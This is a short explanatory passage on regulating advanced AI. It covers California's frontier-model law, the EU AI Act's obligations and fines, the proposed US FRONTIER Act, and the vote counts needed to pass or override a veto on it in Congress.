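Laws in California and the European Union already regulate developers of advanced AI, but neither forbids building beyond-human AI. The California law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers of these models must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for these larger developers. The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be in this group. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue.

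The United States has no comparable federal law. The leading bipartisan proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in June 2026, which would require independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and that her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes.

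Democrats take control of both houses in January, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, the delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. If Trump vetoed the bill, Democrats would need two-thirds of each house to override him, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone voted.
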